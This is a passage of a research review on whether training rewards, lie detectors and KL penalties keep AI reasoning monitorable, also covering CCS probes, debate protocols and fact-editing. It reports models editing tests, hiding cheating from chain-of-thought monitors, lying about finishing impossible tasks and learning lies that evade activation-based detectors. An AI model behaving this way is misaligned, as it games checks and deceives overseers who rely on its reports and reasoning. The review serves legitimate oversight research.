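The monitor's penalty is in conflict with the output reward only because the tests can be edited. Editing them earns the full output reward, but a model that writes about doing so loses it. If the developer locked the tests and no other way to cheat remained, only honest work would earn the output reward. The model could describe that work frankly without losing any reward, so the same penalty would be orthogonal. A researcher therefore can't classify a reward on the reasoning without knowing which behaviours the task rewards, including unintended ones.

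Kaufmann and colleagues classified a set of training environments in this way, trained language models in them and measured how monitorability changed. As they had predicted, rewards in conflict reduced monitorability. These rewards were also difficult to optimise, so the models had trouble earning both parts at once.

The way current models are built helps explain that difficulty. Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, which can do only a limited number of sequential computation steps before writing the next token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that any long enough chain of steps therefore has to pass through the written reasoning at some point. For example, a model might have to report which side of a coin faces up after a long series of flips and turns, but lose points whenever it writes "heads" or "tails" along the way. It would have to either track the coin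 without writing, which may be beyond its ability, or invent a notation the grader doesn't recognise, and training may not find either solution.

This offers some protection, and OpenAI reports that current models are also surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought. But the protection is weakest for misbehaviour that takes little thought. Editing a test is easy, which is probably part of why Baker and colleagues' model could do it without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

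### How far a conflict spreads

The classification predicts the direction of a change but not its size, or how many behaviours it will affect. OpenAI has some evidence on this from training models to be hard to monitor on purpose. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. They measure it as

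$$\text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

where TPR is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags and TNR is the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves alone. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25.

In one run, researchers rewarded a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Monitorability dropped sharply, at first mostly because the model wrote far less. It kept falling after the length settled, and some chains of thought shrank to a single filler word such as "Weasel". In another run, they penalised the model only for mentioning three topics, one of which was cheating on tasks. Monitorability fell slightly in only one of 13 evaluations, the one with impossible programming tasks.

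Both rewards count as in conflict for at least some behaviours, but one did far more damage than the other. Guan and colleagues suspect that the narrow penalty did little because its three topics seldom came up in the training tasks. If so, a screen should also estimate how often the conflict will arise during training, since a penalty that almost never applies can't have much effect. The researchers ran only a few such experiments and make no strong claims, but the result for the narrow penalty is mildly reassuring about penalties that a developer applies by accident.

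### The starting point

All these predictions are about how a reward will change a model's reasoning, and they assume that the reasoning is transparent to begin with. An orthogonal reward only preserves existing monitorability, so if the chain of thought already leaves out what matters, a researcher could correctly classify every reward as harmless and still end up with a model that nobody can monitor.

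There are decent reasons to expect a model's reasoning to be transparent at the start. Baker and colleagues point out that models learn from human text before they learn to reason, so the reasoning that helps them most is likely to be in ordinary language. The architectural argument implies only that, for hard enough tasks, the text contains information the model uses. A model could in principle still use words in a private sense that no reader can decode.

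It also doesn't cover easy tasks. Guan and colleagues gave models tasks that were impossible because a tool or a piece of information was missing, and checked whether the models lied about having finished. They found chains of thought that gave no sign of the lie, probably because telling such a lie takes no written reasoning. When a model doesn't need to write something down, whether it does so is a habit, which training can change more easily than it could if the model needed the writing to do the task.

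Models also differ in how easy they are to monitor to begin with. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that a model trained to control its reasoning was harder to monitor than its base model, even when nobody asked it to hide anything. A researcher applying the rule should therefore measure monitorability before training, because she can't tell from the weights how much of the computation appears in the text.

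### Pressure on the output alone

Because of Baker and colleagues' result, many developers grade only the outputs, not the chain of thought. $R_{\text{cot}}$ is then zero for every text, so nothing can conflict with it and the rule predicts no loss of monitorability. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) found that the reasoning can still become obfuscated in two ways.

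The update rule for reinforcement learning shows how both are possible. Because the model writes the reasoning first and the output afterwards, the probability of the two together splits into a product, and the update becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, R_{\text{out}}(o)\,\big(\nabla \log p_\theta(c) + \nabla \log p_\theta(o \mid c)\big) \,\big]$$

The output reward multiplies both terms in the inner brackets, including the one for the reasoning. If harmless-looking reasoning tends to lead to harmless-looking outputs, that reasoning earns more reward on average, and training makes it more common even though no grader has read it. The reward can also affect the reasoning through the weights $\theta$, which both terms share, so a model that learns to make its answers look safe may make its reasoning look safe too.

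In their discussion of future work, Baker and colleagues noted that developers have to train outputs to comply with usage policies, and that this pressure could leak into the reasoning through shared weights. So they predicted this failure from mechanism before the experiment, but the two-part rule alone doesn't predict it, because it covers only what each grader reads.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability through two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. OpenAI put no direct pressure on the style or content of the reasoning in either run. Average monitorability rose early in both runs and then stayed roughly steady, apart from a considerable dip midway through the Codex run. They conclude that this kind of training doesn't materially reduce monitorability at its current scale, but stress that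 they studied only two runs. In principle, they still expect reinforcement learning to teach models to compress their reasoning, particularly if the developer penalises length.

The policy also assumes that developers know what their graders read, which isn't always true. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a technical error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models, one of which had also been affected by a separate error of the same kind. Redwood thinks that checking 100 random samples of what the reward function received would probably have caught the 8% error. That seems right, because if 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all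 clean is $0.92^{100}$, or about one in 4,000.

OpenAI has had similar accidents. Its analysis, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, found no clear reductions in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* agrees that this rules out a huge and easily measured effect. But the evidence is compatible with serious damage, since the reasoning could have influenced the grader enough to change what the model learned but too little for OpenAI's methods to detect. OpenAI expects monitorability to degrade under enough pressure and still aims not to grade chains of thought.

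### Training with a lie detector

The same kind of conflict can arise when the grader's information comes from the model's activations. Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Raters who work quickly and cheaply may prefer a pleasant lie to the truth because they don't notice it is a lie. A developer could give them a lie detector that flags suspicious answers for a more expensive check, but the model might then learn to tell lies that the detector misses.

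Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with some background information, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the background. They used 5% of the examples to train the detector, a simple classifier that reads activations from a middle layer of the language model. Simulated raters then compared the answers in the remaining examples, valuing an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1.

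It's worth working out what a screen based on these numbers would predict. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

$$2(1 - t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

This is less than the 1 it would get for telling the truth whenever $t$ exceeds one third, so someone who assumed the model would lie this carelessly would predict honesty even with a mediocre detector. However, a model that has learned to tell only undetectable lies gets 2 for each of them whatever $t$ is, so someone who looked for the strategy with the highest reward would predict evasion with any detector that could be fooled.

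Neither prediction held. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with GRPO, an algorithm in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the trained model lied in more than 85% of its answers. When the detector caught 95% of lies, the model lied in only 8%. In one run the detector caught 57% of lies, so lies that made no attempt to evade it would have scored about 0.3 on average, against 1 for honest answers. The model still lied 93% of the time, so it had evidently learned to evade the detector.

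Evasion was always the most rewarding strategy, so the outcome depended on whether training found it. A more accurate detector leaves fewer successful lies for the model to learn from. Exploration also made a large difference. With GRPO, the model tries its own answers and gets direct feedback on which lies succeed. Cundy and Gleave also used DPO, an algorithm that learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, so the model doesn't try its own answers during training. Models trained with DPO lied in under 25% of their answers at realistic detector accuracy.

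The remaining factor was how closely training held the model to its starting point. GRPO maximises

$$R - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model $\pi$ has moved from the original $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Developers usually include this term to stop the model from producing gibberish. Here it also kept the model honest. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a high $\beta$ brought the lying down towards zero, while at values below 0.05 about 90% of answers were lies that escaped detection. At the lowest setting, the answers all followed one stilted template that happened to fool the detector.

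These conditions may be hard to meet in frontier training. The original model had already been trained for honesty, so staying close to it helped, and Cundy and Gleave note that modern pipelines for reasoning models use increasingly low values of $\beta$. Giving GRPO a more accurate reward model generally led to more deception. The detector also read the original model's activations throughout, so the trained model could evade it only by wording its lies differently. The results therefore don't cover a detector that reads the network being trained.

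FAR.AI examined this in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, also described in the overview of the debate. In a programming environment where models learned to cheat on their own, some changed internally until the detector no longer responded, and others wrote justifications for their cheating. When the penalties for triggering the detector and for moving away from the original model were both strong enough, training again produced honest models. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was peculiar to one dataset, though both studies come from the same organisation.

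### The dispute over training against monitors

The general argument against such training is older than these experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours aligned thoughts and partly favours unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned this argument into a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model arrived at it or on the tools that reveal this, because developers rely on those tools to detect misbehaviour. He calls breaking this rule "The Most Forbidden Technique".

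Neel Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, replies that all training optimises some proxy for the desired behaviour. Human ratings of outputs are a proxy too, and people accept training on those. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals, and thinks whether to train on internals depends on facts researchers haven't yet established. Some things developers care about, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was in training, may be much easier to specify using the model's internals.

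Nanda also predicts when such training should work. Gradient descent tends to find whichever solution is easiest to learn. If a model can do well on the task only by breaking the detector, the detector has to be very robust. If there is also an acceptable way to do well, the detector only has to be harder to break than that alternative is to learn. Most of the results fit this prediction. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, tidying up the reasoning was easier than fixing the code, and in Cundy and Gleave's, models learned to be honest when good detectors or a high $\beta$ made evasion hard to find. But the prediction is hard to use in advance, since nobody knows how to measure which solution is easier for a given network without training it.

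Bronson Schoen, a researcher who commented on Nanda's post, thinks there is a principled reason to distinguish outputs from internals. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and then the activations, but one who trains on the activations and sees the bad behaviour disappear has nothing further upstream to check, and may only have taught the network to hide it there. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many different tools, and that if training breaks one kind of detector, another may still work. He is more worried about retraining the detector periodically during the run, which would probably teach the network to be unreadable in general. Another commenter suspects that ordinary reinforcement learning against a fixed detector could also have that effect. Nanda says he doesn't know, and considers this a reason to do the research.

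Schoen's argument is about what a developer loses by training on a detector, and a calculation by Matt MacDermott, which the overview summarises, puts a number on it. Suppose 90% of a developer's training ideas produce misaligned models, and there is a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. If the developer trains a model on an idea, runs the test and throws the model away if it fails, then the chance that a model which passes is aligned is

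$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5$$

If she instead puts the test into the training objective, and the test is easy to get around, every model learns to pass. A pass then gives her no information, and the chance stays at 10%. So the detector, which is very useful as a check, is useless as a reward. Both numbers depend on the test being easy to get around, though, and Cundy and Gleave's honest models show that this isn't always so.

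The experiments support Yudkowsky's description of the danger, since Baker and colleagues found less cheating overall but the rest was harder to detect. They don't support a prohibition as broad as Mowshowitz's, because some rewards on reasoning are orthogonal or aligned, and some detectors have made models honest. Training only on outputs, as Mowshowitz recommends, is also less safe for the reasoning text than it sounds. Nanda is right that the answer depends on the circumstances, but the favourable circumstances so far include an accurate detector and an honest starting model that training stays close to, and a developer may not have either.

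Schoen adds that, in his experience, AI companies will use a technique that helps them unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation. This practical worry seems hard to dismiss, because such a practice puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Classifying a reward before training could shift some of that burden with very little effort. If the reward on the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the task, the developer should have to show, using a measure that wasn't used in training, that the model hasn't learned to hide its reasoning.

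This means changing the monitor proposal so that the monitor isn't part of the reward. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used their monitor to find tasks that allowed cheating, then repaired those tasks. The repairs remove the output reward for cheating, and so remove the conflict. This approach still puts some pressure on the reasoning, because they repair only the flaws their monitor detects, and any cheating the model happens not to write about keeps earning reward. They had found no evidence of this effect when they wrote, but they think it needs further study.

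## Proofs that rule a method out or support it

By classifying a reward, a researcher can tell which way training will probably push a model. A proof can sometimes settle part of a claim about mechanism before any training, by showing that the stated reason for a method fails or that the method works under certain conditions. It needs no computing power, but it covers an idealised version of the method, so somebody still has to check whether real networks meet the conditions. Researchers have done both the proof and the check for contrast-consistent search, for penalties that hold a model near its starting point, and, less completely, for debate between AIs.

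### Finding what a model knows from consistency alone

Cundy and Gleave trained their lie detector on answers already labelled true or false. Nobody can supply such labels for questions that only the model can answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that doesn't need them. They reasoned that a language model probably represents whether a statement is true, since this helps with many tasks. A statement and its negation also can't both be true. If few other features inside the network follow that rule, a search for one that does should find the feature that represents truth.

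Their method, contrast-consistent search or CCS, turns each yes/no question $q$ into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). The model reads both, and the researchers record its activations. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word itself is no longer an obvious difference. Then they train a probe, a small classifier that turns an activation $\phi(x)$ into a number between 0 and 1:

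$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \phi(x) + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ squeezes any number into that range, and training chooses $\theta$ and $b$ to minimise the average over all questions of

$$\big[\,p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\,\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could manage that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the other term adds a cost unless one of the two numbers is close to 0. The probe's answer to the question is the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$, and counts as "yes" above 0.5. (Nothing in the loss determines which side means "true". For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues took whichever labelling scored higher.)

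CCS was right 71.2% of the time across ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a classifier trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80%.

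A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the reasoning behind the method was wrong. Take any property of a question that is either present or absent, such as whether the question mentions an animal, and write $h(q) = 1$ if it does and $h(q) = 0$ if it doesn't. Now imagine a probe with

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

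Putting these values into the consistency term gives

$$\big[\,h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))\,\big]^2 = \big[\,h(q) - h(q)\,\big]^2 = 0$$

The confidence term is $\min\{h(q),\, 1 - h(q)\}^2$, which is also zero because one of the two numbers is always 0. The total loss is therefore zero, the lowest possible, and the probe's answer to every question is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,h(q) + (1 - (1 - h(q)))\,\big] = h(q)$$

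This probe answers "yes" to "Are cats mammals?" and "no" to "Is Paris in France?", because only one of them mentions an animal. It is perfectly consistent and perfectly confident about both. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that imperfect probes have the same problem. Given any probe, one can replace $p$ with $1 - p$ on whichever questions one likes and get different answers at the same loss. (This needs a small correction to the confidence term, which as first written looks only for values near 0 and ignores values near 1.)

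So consistency under negation cannot distinguish truth from other features. But the proof doesn't show that CCS will find the wrong feature. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes in their proof exist mathematically, but that a simple probe on real activations may be unable to represent the same functions or may never learn them in training. They needed experiments to find out what CCS does learn.

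One experiment used CCS to judge whether film reviews were positive from the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. CCS did well until the researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the texts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy then fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes sorted the texts perfectly by the added word. Random words like these are unlikely in real data, so another experiment inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. With a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, this happened only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

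In a subtler version, Alice had a general dislike of capitalism. The prompt began with examples in which she answered questions about the topic of a text, and her dislike led her to answer wrongly whenever the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer about companies in new texts. These probes differed from the accurate ones only in their random starting weights.

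CCS seems to have beaten direct questioning mainly because it used paired "Yes" and "No" texts. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most and makes no use of consistency. The two gave similar answers, and on the original results the simpler technique was about 97–98% as effective. Once the last word is averaged out, truth is often the most prominent remaining difference between the paired texts, and almost any method will find it. This also explains the failures, which should occur whenever another difference is more prominent.

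Internal coherence maximisation, a successor with a different design, has the same weakness. It searches for a logically consistent set of true/false labels that the model can predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test built to defeat it, in which the better of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. The method did no better than guessing, since nothing in the model connects the quality of a poem with the sun. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) still discusses prominent features other than truth as an obstacle. Farquhar and colleagues had expected something like this, because a powerful model has to represent what many different people believe in order to predict what they write. Each person's beliefs are also fairly consistent, so further consistency rules would not single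 out the model's own knowledge.

Going back to human labels has problems too. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a gender-prediction task on which pretrained models far outperform people. The human labels were 60% accurate, and prompting a model with them did not bring out its full ability.

### Holding a model near its starting point

The penalty for moving away from the original model, which helped to keep Cundy and Gleave's models honest, also has to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. Developers hope that the reward model is accurate enough on the kind of text the original model writes, and that a model which stays close to that text can't exploit the errors. The penalty is a multiple $\beta$ of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

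$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $P$ is the trained model and $Q$ is the original. The logarithm measures how much more often the trained model produces output $x$ than the original does, and the average weights each output by how often the trained model produces it. The divergence is zero only when the two models behave identically. An output that becomes a hundred thousand times more likely adds little to the divergence if it is still very rare.

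Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked when the penalty does what developers want. They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an output and $X$ is the reward model's error. The answer turns on how often the error is extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{sx} \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0$$

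In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are a standard example. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, extreme values quickly become so rare that they hardly matter.

For heavy-tailed rewards, Kwa and colleagues proved that some model earns an average reward as high as you like while its KL divergence from the original is as small as you like. Their construction picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the share of outputs with rewards above it to $c/t$. Since those outputs are each worth more than $t$, the average reward rises by about $c$ or more. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

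$$\frac{c}{t}\, \log \frac{c/t}{\Pr(X > t)}$$

Suppose $c = 10$, and compare a heavy tail, $\Pr(X > x) = 1/x^3$, with a light one, $\Pr(X > x) = e^{-x}$. Adding the small correction for the remaining outputs gives these costs:

| Threshold $t$ | Share of outputs raised above it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
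| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The average reward rises by at least about 10 in every row. With the heavy tail, the model can achieve this with almost no divergence, by producing one output in 100,000 with an extremely high score and otherwise behaving as before. If true value is itself light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change its average, so nearly all of the gain in reward is error. With the light tail, the divergence stays at about 10 however high the threshold is.

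Optimising the flawed reward does improve what developers care about if error and true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true value has no upper limit. The average true value of the best model under the penalty then grows without bound as $\beta$ falls towards zero. Kwa and colleagues found the same division, under slightly stronger conditions, when they replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold, so the problem is not specific to KL divergence.

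Which case applies is partly an empirical question, and it is easy to test. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion weights, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences that a chat model had written. Most of the score distributions looked roughly like a bell curve. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for what a real model writes.

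Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A model that used the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.026 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These reward models therefore don't seem to allow large reward gains at low KL divergence. The whole investigation took about 13 hours on one graphics processor. There are more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, too many for any search to cover, so this one may have missed higher rewards. Future reward models may also have heavier tails.

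For the positive result, independence is the condition most likely to fail. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. In their example, true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward equals the true value except for mediocre answers, those with a true value between −1 and 1, where it has noise with a standard deviation of 2. The error still averages zero at every level of true value. About one output in 800 is then a mediocre answer with a reward above 6, while only one in a billion has a true value that high. Selecting for very high reward therefore produces mediocre answers, even though neither the true value nor the error has a heavy tail.

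This could explain a 2023 finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that true quality fell as they optimised harder against small reward models. If reward models are light-tailed, as the measurements suggest, the independence condition must have failed in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback works as well as it does.

The negative result also leaves open whether training would find the models in its construction. Many other models score well, and the training dynamics determine which one is found. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow during training, which might allow true value to grow as well. A developer can also remove the heavy tail by capping the reward, but this can introduce a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to avoid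 huge losses.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training them by rewarding the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a large change to a computer program. One AI writes the change, and the other claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to one step, then to a library that step calls, and finally to which version of the library is installed. The judge can check the version without understanding the program.

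The mathematical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they need. Suppose a debater claims to know the result of a computation with a million steps. She states what the computer's memory held halfway through, and her opponent picks the half he thinks contains an error. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after about 20 rounds the judge checks the single step that is left. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge who can do only a modest amount of work can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long they take. This is almost certainly far more than the judge could solve alone. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* later extended the result to arguments that may be exponentially long, provided a person can understand each step.

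In 2020, they also tested debate on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters soon found tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. The remedy for AI debaters is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and let the opponent question that copy, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since.

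Dishonest debaters had one trick with no remedy, which was to build an argument that both sides knew to be wrong somewhere, though neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano give a simple example with RSA-2048, a huge number whose factors nobody knows. A quick test proves that it has factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has none below some number $X$ and none above $X$. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number.

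A judge might learn to distrust that particular argument, but the ones about physics were harder to tell from honest ones. A debater builds one by picking a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it's wrong. She asserts it, uses it to support her answer, and repeats. She soon has either a true conclusion or some false assumptions that she can use freely, and she doesn't need to know which of her subclaims are false.

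If an argument has 1,000 steps and one error, checking a random step finds the error one time in a thousand. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument of the same length, so the judge can hardly tell the two cases apart.

The 2018 theorem is still correct, but it assumes that the opponent can always tell which half contains the error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters don't have unlimited computing power, judges can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify themselves. The debaters might then as well write out the whole proof and have a model check every line. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no argument short or robust enough for this. An expert may have good reason to be 90% sure of something and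 yet be unable to justify it to a layperson step by step.

### A protocol for debaters with limited power

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that nobody has to find the hidden error. A prover, Alice, defends an answer, and an estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely things are:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob gives a probability for the claim.
2. Alice splits the claim into $q$ subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for their answers.
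3. If Bob's new probabilities don't fit his earlier one, Alice earns the difference, but only if she predicted its direction. If she predicted wrongly, she loses it.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with that. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

Hiding an error no longer helps Alice. If one of the $q$ subclaims is false and neither she nor Bob knows which, Bob gives each a $1/q$ chance of being false. Alice has to pick a subclaim where Bob's estimate is badly wrong, but the one she picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only $1/q$.

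In general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy Alice could use there is a Bob, with somewhat more computing power, who holds her average payoff to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice is right}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where $d$ is the number of rounds, $\eta$ is a small error and $\rho$ measures how fragile the argument is. Apart from $\eta$, Alice can raise this limit only by being right more often. An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim is also sure of an expected payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on nearly all questions, but only if her argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most

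$$\rho \cdot \epsilon$$

The paper's example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two thirds of them do, an opponent has to overturn a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, to reverse the majority. If the doubt is spread evenly over the favourable studies, each is wrong with probability 1/4, so $\rho$ is 4. A proof in which every step must hold is much more fragile. With $q$ steps, each wrong with probability $\epsilon$, the conclusion can fail with probability $q\epsilon$, so $\rho$ equals $q$.

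The protocol therefore rejects some true claims. If every argument Alice can find is fragile, she loses even when she is right, because Bob can give low probabilities to her subclaims and she can't prove him unreasonable. Rejecting true claims is safer than accepting false ones, but the difficulty Barnes and Christiano found has partly moved from false arguments to true ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical subclaims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

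The amount of computation Bob may need is another reason for caution. Its bound contains the factor $q \cdot 2^{3q}$, which is 128 for two subclaims and about ten billion for ten. Yet the protocol saves most when $\rho$ is much smaller than $q$, which requires an argument with plenty of redundant evidence. The bound is only an upper limit, so a better construction might lower it, but screening should include checking whether useful arguments can be both robust and split into only a few parts at a time.

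Even a published proof can contain a mistake. An earlier version of this paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of its authors found and corrected the error. Anyone who had used the earlier theorem to judge whether debate would work would have relied on an unproven guarantee.

So far, experiments have mostly tested simpler debates. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several of these experiments, with both people and language models as judges. The judges were more accurate when two models argued than when a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. These results are encouraging, but the experiments test neither theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave training with their protocol to future work. They advise updating Bob several times for each update to Alice so that she always faces a strong opponent.

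The theorems also cover only whether the answer is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who play honestly can still disclose information in the transcript that they should withhold. A safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) would need further assumptions about training and deployment.

### Existence and training

Researchers have proved that the animal probe, the model that earns enormous rewards with almost no KL penalty, and the capable Bob all exist, but not that gradient descent would produce any of them. The difference is especially clear for Bob, because the procedure that constructs him needs the correct answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the centre of research on how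 people can supervise stronger AIs.

A proof in a method's favour is therefore only about as reliable as its least certain assumption. For the KL penalty, that assumption is independence. For debate, it is probably that enough stable arguments exist and that training finds a good Bob. A researcher can often test such an assumption with much less work than the method would take, as Kwa and colleagues did with the tails of their reward models.

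A counterexample also shows only that a failure is possible, as Christiano's failure stories do, and that failure may never occur in practice. Farquhar and colleagues refuted the reason for expecting CCS to find truth, but CCS had answered 71% of questions correctly. A researcher who dropped it because of the theorem would have lost a method that works when truth is the most prominent feature. She would still have been right to distrust it on a model whose knowledge nobody can check, because she couldn't tell whether the probe had found the truth or Alice's opinion.

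## Using measurements inside a model to predict whether an intervention will work

Researchers can measure the network they actually have instead of proving things about an idealised one. Recording activations only requires running the model, so a measurement that predicted an intervention's effect would let them screen interventions with little compute. Researchers have tried to use such measurements to predict where to edit a network to change a fact it has learned, and which fine-tuning data will make a model's character worse. The prediction about editing failed, although the reasoning behind it seemed obvious, but the prediction about data has done well so far.

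### Locating a fact and editing it

Each layer of a Transformer contains a component called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Several studies suggest that MLPs work like a lookup table, in which the activations for a subject retrieve facts about it. If so, a model's knowledge that the Space Needle is in Seattle should have a location, and causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is meant to find it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the technique with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

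1. The model reads the prompt, and the researchers record its activations. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. The researchers add random noise to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle", and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. They run the noised prompt once more, but at one token and a few neighbouring layers they overwrite the activations with the recorded ones. Then they see how much of the lost probability comes back.

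The tracing effect is the share that comes back:

$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If restoring some layers raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.5, their tracing effect would be 0.499/0.922, or about 0.54. Repeating this for every token and layer maps where the model carries information about the fact.

Meng and colleagues also developed ROME, a method for changing a fact. It takes a prompt, such as "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and a new answer, such as "Sweden". Researchers use false answers to make it easy to see whether the edit worked. ROME alters one matrix in one MLP so that the model retrieves the new answer for that subject. The edit should also hold when someone rephrases the prompt, and it shouldn't change the model's answers about similar subjects. Hase and colleagues mainly measured the rewrite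 score, which is how much the edit raises the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

Researchers expected tracing to guide editing, because replacing a stored fact presumably means changing the weights that store it. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ROME edits layer 6 by default because tracing had shown large average effects in early layers. Edits there work very well, with an average rewrite score of 99%. Many other studies had also confirmed a supposed location by intervening on it and watching the behaviour change, but this check can't show that intervening elsewhere would have failed.

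### What tracing predicted

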